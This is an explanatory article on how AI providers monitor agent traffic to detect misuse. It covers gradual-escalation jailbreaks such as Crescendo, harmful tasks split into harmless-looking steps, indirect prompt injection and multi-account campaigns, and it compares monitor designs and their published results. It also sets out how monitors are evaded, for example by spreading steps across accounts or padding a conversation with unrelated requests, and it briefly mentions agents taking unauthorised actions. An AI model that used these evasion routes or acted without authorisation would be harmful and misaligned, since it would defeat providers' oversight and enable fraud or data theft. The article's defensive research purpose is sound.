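# Detecting misuse of AI agents from patterns in how people use them

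## What monitoring users means and why one message is not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running code or sending email, over many steps. The company that runs the model, called the provider, can see the traffic to it. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they also run a monitor, a separate system that reads the agent's interactions and scores or flags them. A flag means that a message, a conversation or an account may involve misuse. The response, which can range from a closer look to a ban, is decided separately.

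The simplest monitor reads one message at a time and either blocks it or lets it through. This is not enough, because people who mean harm don't reliably say so. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that in known incidents, which range from cyberattacks to surveillance for authoritarian governments, the harm is rarely contained in a single request. It is spread across a long conversation, weeks of one person's use, or several accounts, and a monitor has to read at least that much to find it.

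### What passes between user, agent and tools

When someone asks an agent to find plumbers and email them for quotes, the model writes a structured call that names a tool, such as web search, and gives the search terms. A program runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result, calls the email tool, reads the confirmation and continues until it has an answer for the user. The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for Claude models.

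How much the provider can see depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, where it can observe both the operation and the result. Far more often, the customer's software runs the tool. Anthropic then receives the customer's description of the tool, the model's call and any result that is returned, but never the software. A tool with an innocent name could do something quite different, and the provider would have only the result to go by. The provider also can't see what the user later does with the answer.

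*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduces a notation for this exchange that makes monitors easier to compare. Each message is a triple of sender, receiver and content, and the messages up to turn t form a trace, τₜ = (m₁, …, mₜ). A monitor is defined by which part of the trace it reads, after which messages it gives a score, and how it computes that score. It raises a flag the first time the score reaches a threshold θ. A single-message filter is a monitor that reads only mₜ.

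All this requires the provider to put the trace together, which it cannot always do. Some customers of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, send requests without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions cannot join such requests into one trajectory, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of its models.

### Where the harm starts

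An agent can do harm because its user wants it to, because a third party has put instructions into something it reads, or because it goes wrong by itself. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on the safety of long agent tasks, divides the causes the same way, into user, environment and agent. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, has four categories because it separates what an agent observes from the outside tools it calls.

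Third parties usually cause harm through indirect prompt injection. A web page or an email contains text telling the agent to do something, such as forward its user's files, and the agent obeys as though the user had asked. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation, only a place to leave text that the agent will read. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, for example when it misinterprets a vague instruction and deletes the wrong folder.

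Detecting misuse from patterns of use concerns harm that the user directs. The reason to treat it separately from injected instructions has less to do with detection than with what happens after a flag, since one monitor can probably detect both. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on split-up harmful tasks and on injected instructions, and measured them by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful trace above a random harmless one. A monitor that judged what all the tasks in the conversation added up to reached an AUC of 0.96 on the split-up tasks but 0.52, about chance, on the injections. When it judged the agent's latest action instead, it reached 0.95 on the split-up tasks and 0.99 on the injections.

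When an agent is hijacked, its user is the victim, so a mark on that user's account would count against the wrong person. If the agent itself fails, the remedy is to halt the task or improve the model. Checking a user's other activity helps only when the user is directing the misuse. OpenAI also plans separately for malicious users and for a model that takes unauthorised actions, and it runs a different monitor for each.

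### Gradual escalation and task decomposition

A multi-turn jailbreak uses several messages to get a model to give help it should refuse. One method is gradual escalation, in which each request moves slightly closer to a forbidden goal. For example, a restaurant owner might ask an agent to summarise the restaurant's online reviews, then to write polite replies to the bad ones. The owner might then ask for an example of what a happy customer would write, then for a dozen examples in different voices, and finally for the agent to post them. Honest owners often make the early requests, and no request is much bolder than the one before it.

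Task decomposition means splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. A ticket tout might ask one day for a script that detects when a web page changes, another day for help filling in a checkout form automatically, and later for a way to manage a few hundred email addresses. Together, these let the tout buy up a concert's tickets despite the limit per customer. Pramod and colleagues formally define the tactic as a set of requests q₁, …, qₖ that jointly accomplish a harmful goal h (⋃ᵢ qᵢ ⊨ h), though no single request does (qᵢ ⊭ h for every i).

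A single-message filter fails on these for different reasons. It can't detect escalation because escalation is a change from one message to the next. The restaurant owner's last request is harmful, but only a reader who knows what "them" refers to can tell. Even a perfect understanding of each of the tout's messages would not help, since by definition none of them is harmful on its own. If a provider lowered the filter's threshold enough to catch the checkout script, the filter would also catch everyone else who writes checkout scripts.

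Pramod and colleagues compared monitors on 582 harmful tasks, each split up within one conversation, and 583 harmless counterparts. With the monitors set to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96% of the harmful ones, compared with 78% for one that read only the agent's current message.

The 78% probably overstates how well single-message filters work. That monitor checked every message the agent wrote, and flagging any one of them counted as a success. It also read the agent's side of the conversation, and an agent that has followed a conversation tends to mention what it is working on, so each message contains some of the context. An AI model wrote the agent's messages and the tool results. Few providers could accept flags on a tenth of their harmless traffic.

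### What a monitor can judge

A monitor can judge a single message, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts. Each broader scope gives it more evidence but also means more surveillance, a word that Pramod and colleagues themselves use for monitoring.

Judging messages one by one takes little compute and is quick enough to happen before the user sees an answer. OpenAI scans messages in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content touches on biological, chemical or cyber risks, and a slower reasoning model examines what the classifier flags and can block the reply. The provider doesn't need to store anything, so this method suits customers with zero data retention, whose traffic the provider does not keep. OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks* describes additional checks on these customers' individual requests.

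Monitoring a whole conversation adds order and context that a single message lacks. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation may. A monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 messages over a conversation of n messages. For 70 messages, that is 2,485, compared with 70 for a filter that reads each message once. Caching and summaries reduce this work. Either the user waits for the monitor, or the monitor runs alongside the agent and may flag a problem only after the agent has acted, for example by sending an email. The monitor intrudes on privacy by reading the whole conversation, including any personal matters, but it can discard what it read when the conversation ends.

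*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) points out that the agent starts each conversation afresh, while the user does not. A standard monitor judges one conversation or agent session at a time, so it has no memory of earlier ones either. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier conversations or accounts and uses it in later judgements, so it can consider the tout's three requests together.

Microsoft looks at how often and how severely a customer's prompts and the model's outputs trigger its classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for account-level misuse. Reading summaries takes less work than rereading everything, but this kind of analysis often happens after the misuse has occurred.

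Monitoring users also requires keeping records on everyone, because nobody knows in advance whose history will matter. For example, security professionals must have data retention switched on to join an Anthropic programme that lets them do legitimate work Anthropic's safeguards might otherwise interrupt. Account records may also combine the activity of many people, since a business that builds on OpenAI's models may have thousands of users behind one account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to each user's traffic. Without the identifiers, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation over one user's behaviour.

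A tout with five accounts can get past all of this. Brown and colleagues found that, at modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of attacks spread over several accounts. Their alternative groups similar requests from different users as they arrive, and has a language model read a group's requests together once enough suspicion has built up. In simulated traffic, about 99% of requests went through with negligible extra delay, and the rest had to wait for the language model's review. Monitoring across accounts gives a provider a chance of seeing a whole campaign, meaning all the activity that serves one harmful goal, across however many sessions and accounts. It also reduces privacy, because the monitor compares each user with strangers and a person may come under review partly because of what those strangers asked.

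### Counting the mistakes

A monitor can miss harm, and it can flag the innocent. Ten invented conversations are enough to define the usual measures.

| | What the user is doing | Harmful? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answering a restaurant's bad reviews | no | no |
| 2 | Posting fake reviews of one's own restaurant | yes | yes |
| 3 | Watching a library page for new opening hours | no | no |
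| 4 | Building a ticket-buying bot | yes | yes |
| 5 | Writing fake reviews to train a fake-review detector | no | yes |
| 6 | Testing the checkout form of one's own shop | no | yes |
| 7 | Building a ticket-buying bot in between other chores | yes | no |
| 8 | Translating a menu | no | no |
| 9 | Posting fake reviews of a rival hotel | yes | yes |
| 10 | Planning a trip to a concert | no | no |

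Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 2 of 6, or 33%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 3 of 5, or 60%. Honest users will care most about the false-positive rate, because it is their chance of being wrongly flagged. Someone reviewing the flags will notice precision first, and it falls steeply when misuse is much rarer than the four in ten here.

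Published figures sometimes use different units for missed misuse and false positives. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor stops any one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by conversation. The unit matters because false positives add up across a user's conversations. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, an honest user with 100 conversations has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one flag. A provider that suspended every account with a flag would suspend most honest users with that many conversations.

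### Behaviour as evidence of intent

A ticket tout and a shop's web developer can ask for the same checkout script. Anthropic calls all security capabilities dual use, meaning that they serve both defenders and attackers. The tout and the developer differ in purpose, which shows, if it shows at all, in what else they ask for. A user's behaviour is therefore an oversight signal, because it carries evidence about intent that no single output contains.

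By Bayes' rule, the odds of misuse after seeing a pattern equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(pattern | misuse) / P(pattern | honest use). Suppose every tout asks for all three pieces of the ticket bot, and one honest user in ten asks for any given piece. A tout is then ten times as likely as an honest user to ask for that piece, but if touts are rare enough, most such requests still come from honest users. If honest requests for the three pieces were independent, a tout would be 10³ = 1,000 times as likely as an honest user to ask for all three. But a developer at a legitimate ticket agency may need all three, so the true ratio is smaller, by an amount that can't be determined from the conversations alone.

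Isak and Dressman put little trust in stated intent, since anyone can call a request a class project. They would have the monitor keep a separate record of what a user has obtained, because outputs and the effects of tool calls are harder to disguise. This seems right, but that record alone doesn't distinguish someone misusing the agent from the honest developer, who has obtained the same three pieces.

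A monitor can also judge interactions better if it knows what the agent is for. Analysing a malicious prompt may be part of an AI security agent's job, but a travel-planning agent has no good reason to follow one. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) had a classifier sort 887 interactions with 35 agents into legitimate use, requests outside the agent's job, deliberate repurposing and outright attacks. Giving the classifier a structured profile of the agent's purpose instead of its raw configuration raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 45% to 79%. For requests outside the agent's job, the score rose from 8% to 76%. People who make those requests mean no harm, so a monitor should not confuse them with attackers.

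Providers still have people review what automated systems flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that these systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent, so trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look at behaviour over time. Even then, the intent may remain unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a case in which Anthropic came across research on the chikungunya virus at a military institute that was gain-of-function work (work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities). The company was concerned but did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon.

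## Detecting gradual escalation within a conversation

Until 2024, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests mostly used single messages. That year Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described Crescendo, a jailbreak that escalates gradually over several turns. It begins with harmless background and builds each new request on the model's last answer (Ozmen and Majumdar, *PSYCHOPASS*, 2026). *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) introduced MHJ, a dataset of 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, containing 2,912 prompts. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), these human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-message attacks. Defences that stopped most single-message attacks therefore failed over longer conversations, though the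 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra turns from that of using human attackers.

One reason may be that the model itself represents the last step as harmless. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless text by a model's internal activations. It then took the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model was given. When the model was given more of it, the classifier generally labelled less of the same answer as harmful. Five conversations is a small sample, but the result is a reason to use a separate monitor to detect escalation instead of relying on the agent to notice it.

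### Adding up the scores of single turns

The simplest such monitor scores every turn (a user's message and the reply) and keeps a running sum. Suppose each turn gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and an alarm goes off at 0.7. The restaurant owner who ends up posting fake reviews makes five requests, which score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the alarm stays silent. For the running sum S, the monitor adds each new score, subtracts 0.2 (about what an ordinary turn scores in this invented example) and goes back to zero if the result is negative:

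S ← max(0, S + score − 0.2)

| Turn | Request | Score | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the restaurant's reviews | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Draft polite replies to the bad ones | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Show what a happy customer would write | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Write a dozen of these in different voices | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | Post them | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With a limit of 0.5 on S, the monitor raises a flag at turn five. If a journalist asks about fake reviews between other tasks, the turns might score 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, and 0.3. Each lower-scoring turn cancels the rise before it, so S never goes above 0.1.

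Without the subtraction, S would grow in every conversation, and any long one would eventually be flagged. Without the return to zero, a hundred innocent turns would push S so far below zero that a later escalation might never raise it to the limit.

Averaging turn scores doesn't work. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, notes that if every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 however long the conversation lasts, so an alarm at 0.7 never goes off. Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of turns that look suspicious. It adds more for several kinds of suspicious phrase, for steadily rising scores and for near-identical retries. The turn scores come from fixed text patterns, so the monitor needs no AI model. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them from WildChat, a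 public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

However, Corll built nearly all of those attacks out of known jailbreak phrases. The monitor caught none of a separate set of Crescendo-style attacks, because their messages contained no such phrases and the turn scores added up to zero. The restaurant owner's "Post them" would also score close to zero without its context.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, therefore score each turn in the light of what came before. They feed the conversation, up to the user's latest message, into an open model with 7 billion parameters and read its internal activations. A small network turns these into a risk score rₜ, and the running sum then uses the log-odds of that score:

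Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + log(rₜ / (1 − rₜ)) − κ)

κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations and serves the same purpose as the 0.2 above. On the log-odds scale, a risk score of 0.5 becomes 0 and a score of 0.99 becomes about 4.6, so one very suspicious turn can count as much as many mildly suspicious ones. When G is close to its limit, another network simulates how the conversation might continue with a hostile user and with a harmless one. If the two simulations differ enough, the monitor raises the alarm early.

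On three sets of multi-turn jailbreaks, this system flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of the harmless conversations and raised alarms an average of just over one turn before the model complied. On the main set, it caught 88.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.9% of the harmless conversations. When Yan and colleagues removed the running sum, the system caught 93.8% of the attacks and raised alarms earlier, but it flagged 13.8% of the harmless conversations.

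This rule, which statisticians call CUSUM, dates from 1954. Yan and colleagues cite a proof that it detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The classical proof assumes independent scores and a sudden change from one known distribution to another. Turns in a conversation depend on one another and escalation is gradual, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the rule will work well here, though it may.

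### Having a language model read the whole conversation

A language model can also judge the transcript directly, without scoring each turn separately. It is instructed to assess whether the user is steering the conversation towards something forbidden, and it returns a verdict or a risk score. Pramod and colleagues' whole-conversation monitor worked this way.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on 5,856 jailbreak conversations and 8,182 safe ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, catching 78.3% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 5.8% of the safe conversations. The older Claude Sonnet 4 caught 59.1% and wrongly flagged 3.8%. A Llama model that read only the last four turns caught 36.2%. The paper doesn't describe the Claude models' instructions, and better ones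 could change these figures. Newer models would probably do better too, since each newer Claude model in the test caught more jailbreaks.

More context doesn't always help. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models either the whole conversation or only its last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation, and three did worse. GPT-5 nano's F1 score was 0.65 with the last five turns and 0.58 with the whole conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless opening dilutes the evidence of an attack. All four models were small. Half of the attacks had seven turns or fewer, so the last five covered most of a typical attack. A provider that wants a cheap monitor should probably test it with both the whole conversation and only the latest turns.

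Near-perfect results are a reason to check the test set. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), GPT-4o mini achieved an AUC of about 1.0 when judging complete transcripts from a synthetic benchmark. Llama Guard 3, a small moderation model, did equally well, but its AUC fell to 0.695 on attacks that people had written.

### Training a classifier on sequences of turns

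A strong language model is expensive to run on every conversation. Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, trained a much smaller classifier for the purpose. It works in two stages:

1. An encoder reads each turn separately, up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It also keeps an embedding for every token.
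2. A second network compares the embeddings of up to 24 turns with one another. This lets it learn, for example, that a user has come back to a subject the model refused to discuss earlier. It can also look up individual tokens within a turn, and it ends with a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Reading the turns separately avoids most of the computation. For 24 turns of 256 tokens each, a network that compares every token with every other token makes 6,144² ≈ 37.7 million comparisons per layer. An encoder that reads each turn separately makes 24 × 256² ≈ 1.6 million, and the second network adds comparatively little.

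On the same 14,038 conversations, this classifier caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations, about half the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a plain average of the turn embeddings, recall fell to 75.6% and false positives rose to 4.6%. Averaging embeddings, much like averaging turn scores, dilutes the few turns that reveal a jailbreak.

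The comparison with Claude is somewhat unequal because the classifier had trained on 98,626 conversations that covered most of the attack types in the test, including some task decomposition, although Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training data. They scored each conversation only once, at the user's last message. A live monitor that scores after every message has more chances to catch an attack early but also to raise a false alarm, so its false-positive rate may well be higher than 2.8%.

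Albrethsen and colleagues, of the company Highflame, use a recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it after each turn:

hₜ = RNN(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Here eₜ is the embedding of the user's latest message and h is the memory. The monitor doesn't reprocess old messages, so each turn takes about 19 milliseconds regardless of the conversation's length. The memory covers one conversation, unlike notes that a monitor keeps across conversations.

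In a test on 210 jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, the recurrent network caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. That works out to a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. GPT-5 nano had nearly the same false-positive rate but caught only 55% of the jailbreaks. Some of the recurrent network's false alarms came from conversations with complex tool calls, where it seems to have misclassified technical instructions as an attack. This matters for agents because their ordinary work consists largely of tool calls.

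### Reasoning about intent before each answer

The classifiers above give a reviewer a number with little explanation. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out its reasoning about the user's intent before every reply. The model first lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, such as a gradual narrowing towards a harmful subject or a claim to authority. It then makes the best case for both a harmless and a harmful reading, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. It uses these to derive a risk score from 1 to 5. The model answers fully at a score of 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

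TRACE runs inside the model that answers the user, so it is more a defence than a monitor. But a provider could give the same procedure to a separate monitor, which would raise a flag when the score is high and show reviewers the reasons.

Miah and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and attacked it with seven multi-turn methods, using 120 harmful goals not used in training. On average, the attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% against the same model without the training and 31.4% against the next-best defence. Crescendo's success rate fell from 74.2% to 14.2%. The two attack methods absent from training succeeded about 20% of the time.

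The model's reasoning seems to track the escalation. During attacks, the model noted signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and it almost never noted any in ordinary conversations. The reasoning adds about 250 tokens to each turn of an ordinary conversation, which the provider pays for.

The closest measure to a false-positive rate is how often the model fails to fully answer a harmless question. On two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it failed 6.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the untrained model. These were single prompts, so the test doesn't measure how the model treats an honest user who approaches a sensitive subject over several turns.

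### Following the path through embedding space

If an attacker has to move a conversation towards a forbidden subject, that movement might be detectable. Ozmen and Majumdar turn each message into an embedding, so a conversation of N messages becomes a path through the points v₁, …, v_N. They measure the path's total length, L = Σ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖, and the distance from start to finish, D = ‖v_N − v₁‖. The ratio D/L is close to 1 when a conversation moves straight to a new subject and close to 0 when it returns to where it began. A simple classifier uses these measurements and others, such as when sudden jumps occur.

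Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and tested how well the classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones. The AUC was 0.99, but mostly because failed attacks were longer. They always ran to the maximum of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns it was 0.61, so there may be a weak early signal.

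Every conversation in this experiment was an attack, so the experiment did not measure a false-positive rate for ordinary users. The precision and recall of the best version of the classifier imply that it labelled about 40% of the failed attacks as successes.

The problem with length goes beyond this method. Mishra and colleagues found that in the version of the CoSafe dataset they examined, every escalating conversation has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counts messages would get a perfect score. In their own benchmark, each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and both have eight user messages. Anyone evaluating a monitor can easily check for this problem by measuring how well conversation length alone separates harmful conversations from harmless ones.

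### Gradient signals

A provider can also look for signs of harm inside the model. A gradient describes how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. GradSafe, a method for single prompts, computes the gradient for a reply that begins with "Sure" and compares its direction with the average direction for known harmful prompts. A closer match makes the prompt more suspicious. This requires access to the model's parameters, which a provider has for its own models.

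*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) extends GradSafe to dialogue. The method moves a window over the user's messages, scores the text in each window and keeps the highest score. The researchers used the 537 MHJ conversations as attacks. With a window of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against synthetic harmless conversations and 0.76 against 2,000 real ones from WildChat.

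The effect on false alarms was worse. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the difference may come from length, since most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns. Some of the real conversations labeled harmless contained jailbreak templates, so a few of the false alarms were arguably correct. Neither explanation seems likely to account for such a large difference.

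When tested against real conversations, the method worked best on one message at a time, but even then it caught only about half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%. It did worse on Crescendo attacks. Using 149 successful ones, Sheta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for windows of three, which means the method usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations.

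A likely reason is that this detector reads only the user's messages, while in a Crescendo attack the harmful material tends to appear in the model's replies. The result also fits what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw inside the model. Although adding earlier messages to the text blurs a gradient, a capable language model can use them to interpret the latest request. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC never exceeded 0.59 and the whole conversation worked better than any window, so the best window size doesn't carry over from one model to another.

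### Harmless conversations that deepen

Learning and writing also proceed step by step. A student writing a thesis on fake reviews might ask how common they are, what gives them away, and what a convincing one looks like, then request a few dozen to test a detector. If the turn scores rise as they did for the restaurant owner, the running sum is the same for both users. A crime novelist might spend an hour working through a character's childhood, then the grudge, then the murder. The subject gets steadily darker, and the conversation's path through embedding space may be as direct as an attacker's.

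These users might differ from attackers in how much practical detail they ask for and what they have the agent do. A novelist has to convince readers that a character can pick a lock, which takes less detail than actually picking one. The student never asks the agent to post the reviews. A language model that reads the whole conversation could detect such differences, but a sum of scores or the shape of a path probably couldn't reveal them.

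Most of the tests contain few conversations of this kind, or don't report on them separately:

| Detector | Harmless cases in the test | Do they deepen towards a sensitive subject? | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | AI-written conversations on the same topics as the attacks | Possibly, but without any turn that looked harmful | 6.6–8.0% |
| Corll | Mostly real conversations without toxic turns | Some role-play and fiction | 1.2% |
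| Albrethsen and colleagues | 800 conversations from general chat, tool use and similar sources | Not chosen for this | about 3.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 8,182 conversations, including deliberate look-alikes | Yes, some | 2.8% overall |
| Miah and colleagues | Single prompts that sound dangerous | No, only in the training data | 6.7% not fully answered |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | None | No | none |
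| Sheta and colleagues | 2,000 real conversations | Probably some, without labels | 90.9% with the synthetic threshold |

Two of these tests excluded some of the most important cases, harmless conversations that look harmful. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation for each attack, and regenerated it if their safety classifiers flagged even one turn. Corll used only WildChat conversations in which every turn was labelled non-toxic. A novelist's murder scene might fail either check. Corll's false alarms still included role-play and creative writing, because they contain phrases such as instructions to stay in character.

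Hu and colleagues come closest to a proper test. By their breakdown, about 1,440 of their 8,182 safe conversations are look-alikes, including conversations that grow more complex in the way attacks do, very long ones, and discussions of security testing. But they don't report a separate false-positive rate for these. Their overall rate of 2.8% means about 230 false alarms, and if all of those were look-alikes, the rate for that group would be 16%. In addition, an AI model wrote most of the look-alikes, and the gradient experiment shows that results on synthetic conversations can carry over badly to real ones.

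Miah and colleagues produced suitable cases for training by taking 600 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and having an AI model write up to three earlier turns that lead up to each one. A provider could build a test set the same way, add real conversations from students and writers, and match both to the attacks in topic and length. It should report the false-positive rate for these conversations separately, since the overall rate can be low just because most conversations are about everyday subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets.

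## Detecting a harmful task split into harmless-looking steps

Task decomposition may not leave the kind of trend that a monitor can look for in gradual escalation. The ticket tout asks for a script that watches a web page, help with a checkout form and a way to manage email addresses. These requests could come in any order, and none is more suspicious than the others. If each scored 0.1, a running sum that subtracts 0.2 per turn would stay at zero.

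By definition, the requests together accomplish a harmful goal h that no single one accomplishes. Pramod and colleagues also express this in terms of what a monitor can infer. The harmful goal looks very unlikely if the monitor reads only the latest message mₜ, P(h | mₜ) ≈ 0, but becomes almost certain if it also reads the earlier messages τₜ₋₁, P(h | τₜ₋₁, mₜ) → 1. Unrelated requests in between don't change the result, so the tout still ends up with a ticket bot even after also asking for a menu translation and a birthday poem.

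The definition rules out a single request that achieves the whole goal, but it allows requests that do lesser harm. Someone who is using an agent to steal a company's financial data will probably have the agent log in with another person's password at some point, and a monitor can flag that login without any information about the goal. This helps explain how a monitor given only the agent's current message still caught 78% of the split-up tasks.

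Attackers have split harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps in attacks on real targets, such as an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They can also send each step from a different account, as in the attacks Brown and colleagues studied. The rest of this section covers steps within one conversation.

### Rereading the requests at every step

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a monitor that rereads all of the user's requests whenever a new one arrives. A language model estimates the probability that the requests so far serve a harmful goal, and the monitor halts the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. The monitor doesn't need the agent's reply, so it can judge a request before the agent acts on it.

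To test this, they created DecomposedHarm, a dataset of split-up tasks. Pramod and colleagues later used the split-up tasks and harmless counterparts from its section on agents, where the harmful tasks were adapted from an earlier collection called AgentHarm. Each harmful task is split into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and people checked the splits. A label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, which is the last request in 479 of the 582 tasks.

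Pramod and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues compared ten models as monitors. Small models whose instructions included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost. Mixing in random harmless requests made the harmful tasks harder to recognise. The scoring was generous in that any flag at or before the marked request counted as a full success, even one on the very first request.

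Pramod and colleagues ran the same instructions on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The simplest version caught 94% of the harmful tasks while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. The versions with worked examples did worse. They gave the highest possible score to 10% to 31% of the harmless tasks, so no threshold could separate those tasks from the harmful ones.

They also tested mixing in unrelated requests. Between each pair of harmful requests, they inserted a harmless one with a probability of one half, which lengthened the average conversation from 30 messages to 42. Recall fell by at most five percentage points across all their monitors. That is reassuring, but a patient user could put far more ordinary work between the steps.

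*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for a sequential monitor tested on chat conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the monitor blocked 35% of the harmless conversations and missed 41% of the harmful ones. The attacks were harder to detect because an AI attacker chose each question after reading the previous answer. The harmless conversations also used the same technical vocabulary as the attacks, whereas the harmless cases in DecomposedHarm are ordinary multi-step tasks, so a detection rate for split-up tasks means little without a description of the harmless cases.

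Rereading only the requests takes fairly little compute. For a typical task with seven requests, the monitor reads 28 requests in total, while a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each of 30 messages reads 465 messages, including tool results that can be very long. Small models also work well. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 when it judged the whole conversation.

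Having the monitor reason at length before each score takes much more compute and may not help. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning made Gemma write 49 to 80 times as much text and raised its AUC by 0.01 to 0.04. It made a larger Qwen model write 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered its AUC. These results conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings, so a provider should test step-by-step reasoning on its own monitor before adopting it.

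### When a split-up task becomes harmful

Most earlier tests asked whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to measure when it does so as well. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts:

- 1,165 tasks from DecomposedHarm, harmful and harmless, with the agent's work filled in
- 582 of the harmful tasks again, with unrelated requests mixed in
- 1,644 copies of harmful conversations in which the agent refuses partway through
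- 2,828 conversations in which a tool result contains an injected instruction, which the agent follows in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947

They ran 17 monitor configurations on these. Fourteen were different ways of instructing a language model, and three used ready-made moderation models.

A monitor gets credit for timely detection only if its first flag falls inside the harm window, W = [E, O_exec]. The window opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to doing something harmful in itself, and closes at O_exec, the tool call that carries out the user's overall goal.

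For example, in one transcript from the benchmark, a user has an agent steal financial data from a fictional company by phishing (tricking employees into sending their passwords). The transcript has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts the phishing email | early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it to employees | timely (the window opens) |
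| 32 | Sends it | timely |
| 44 | Saves the passwords that come back | timely |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | timely |
| 67 | Commits to emailing the stolen data to the user's contact | timely |
| 68 | Sends the data | timely (the window closes) |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | late |

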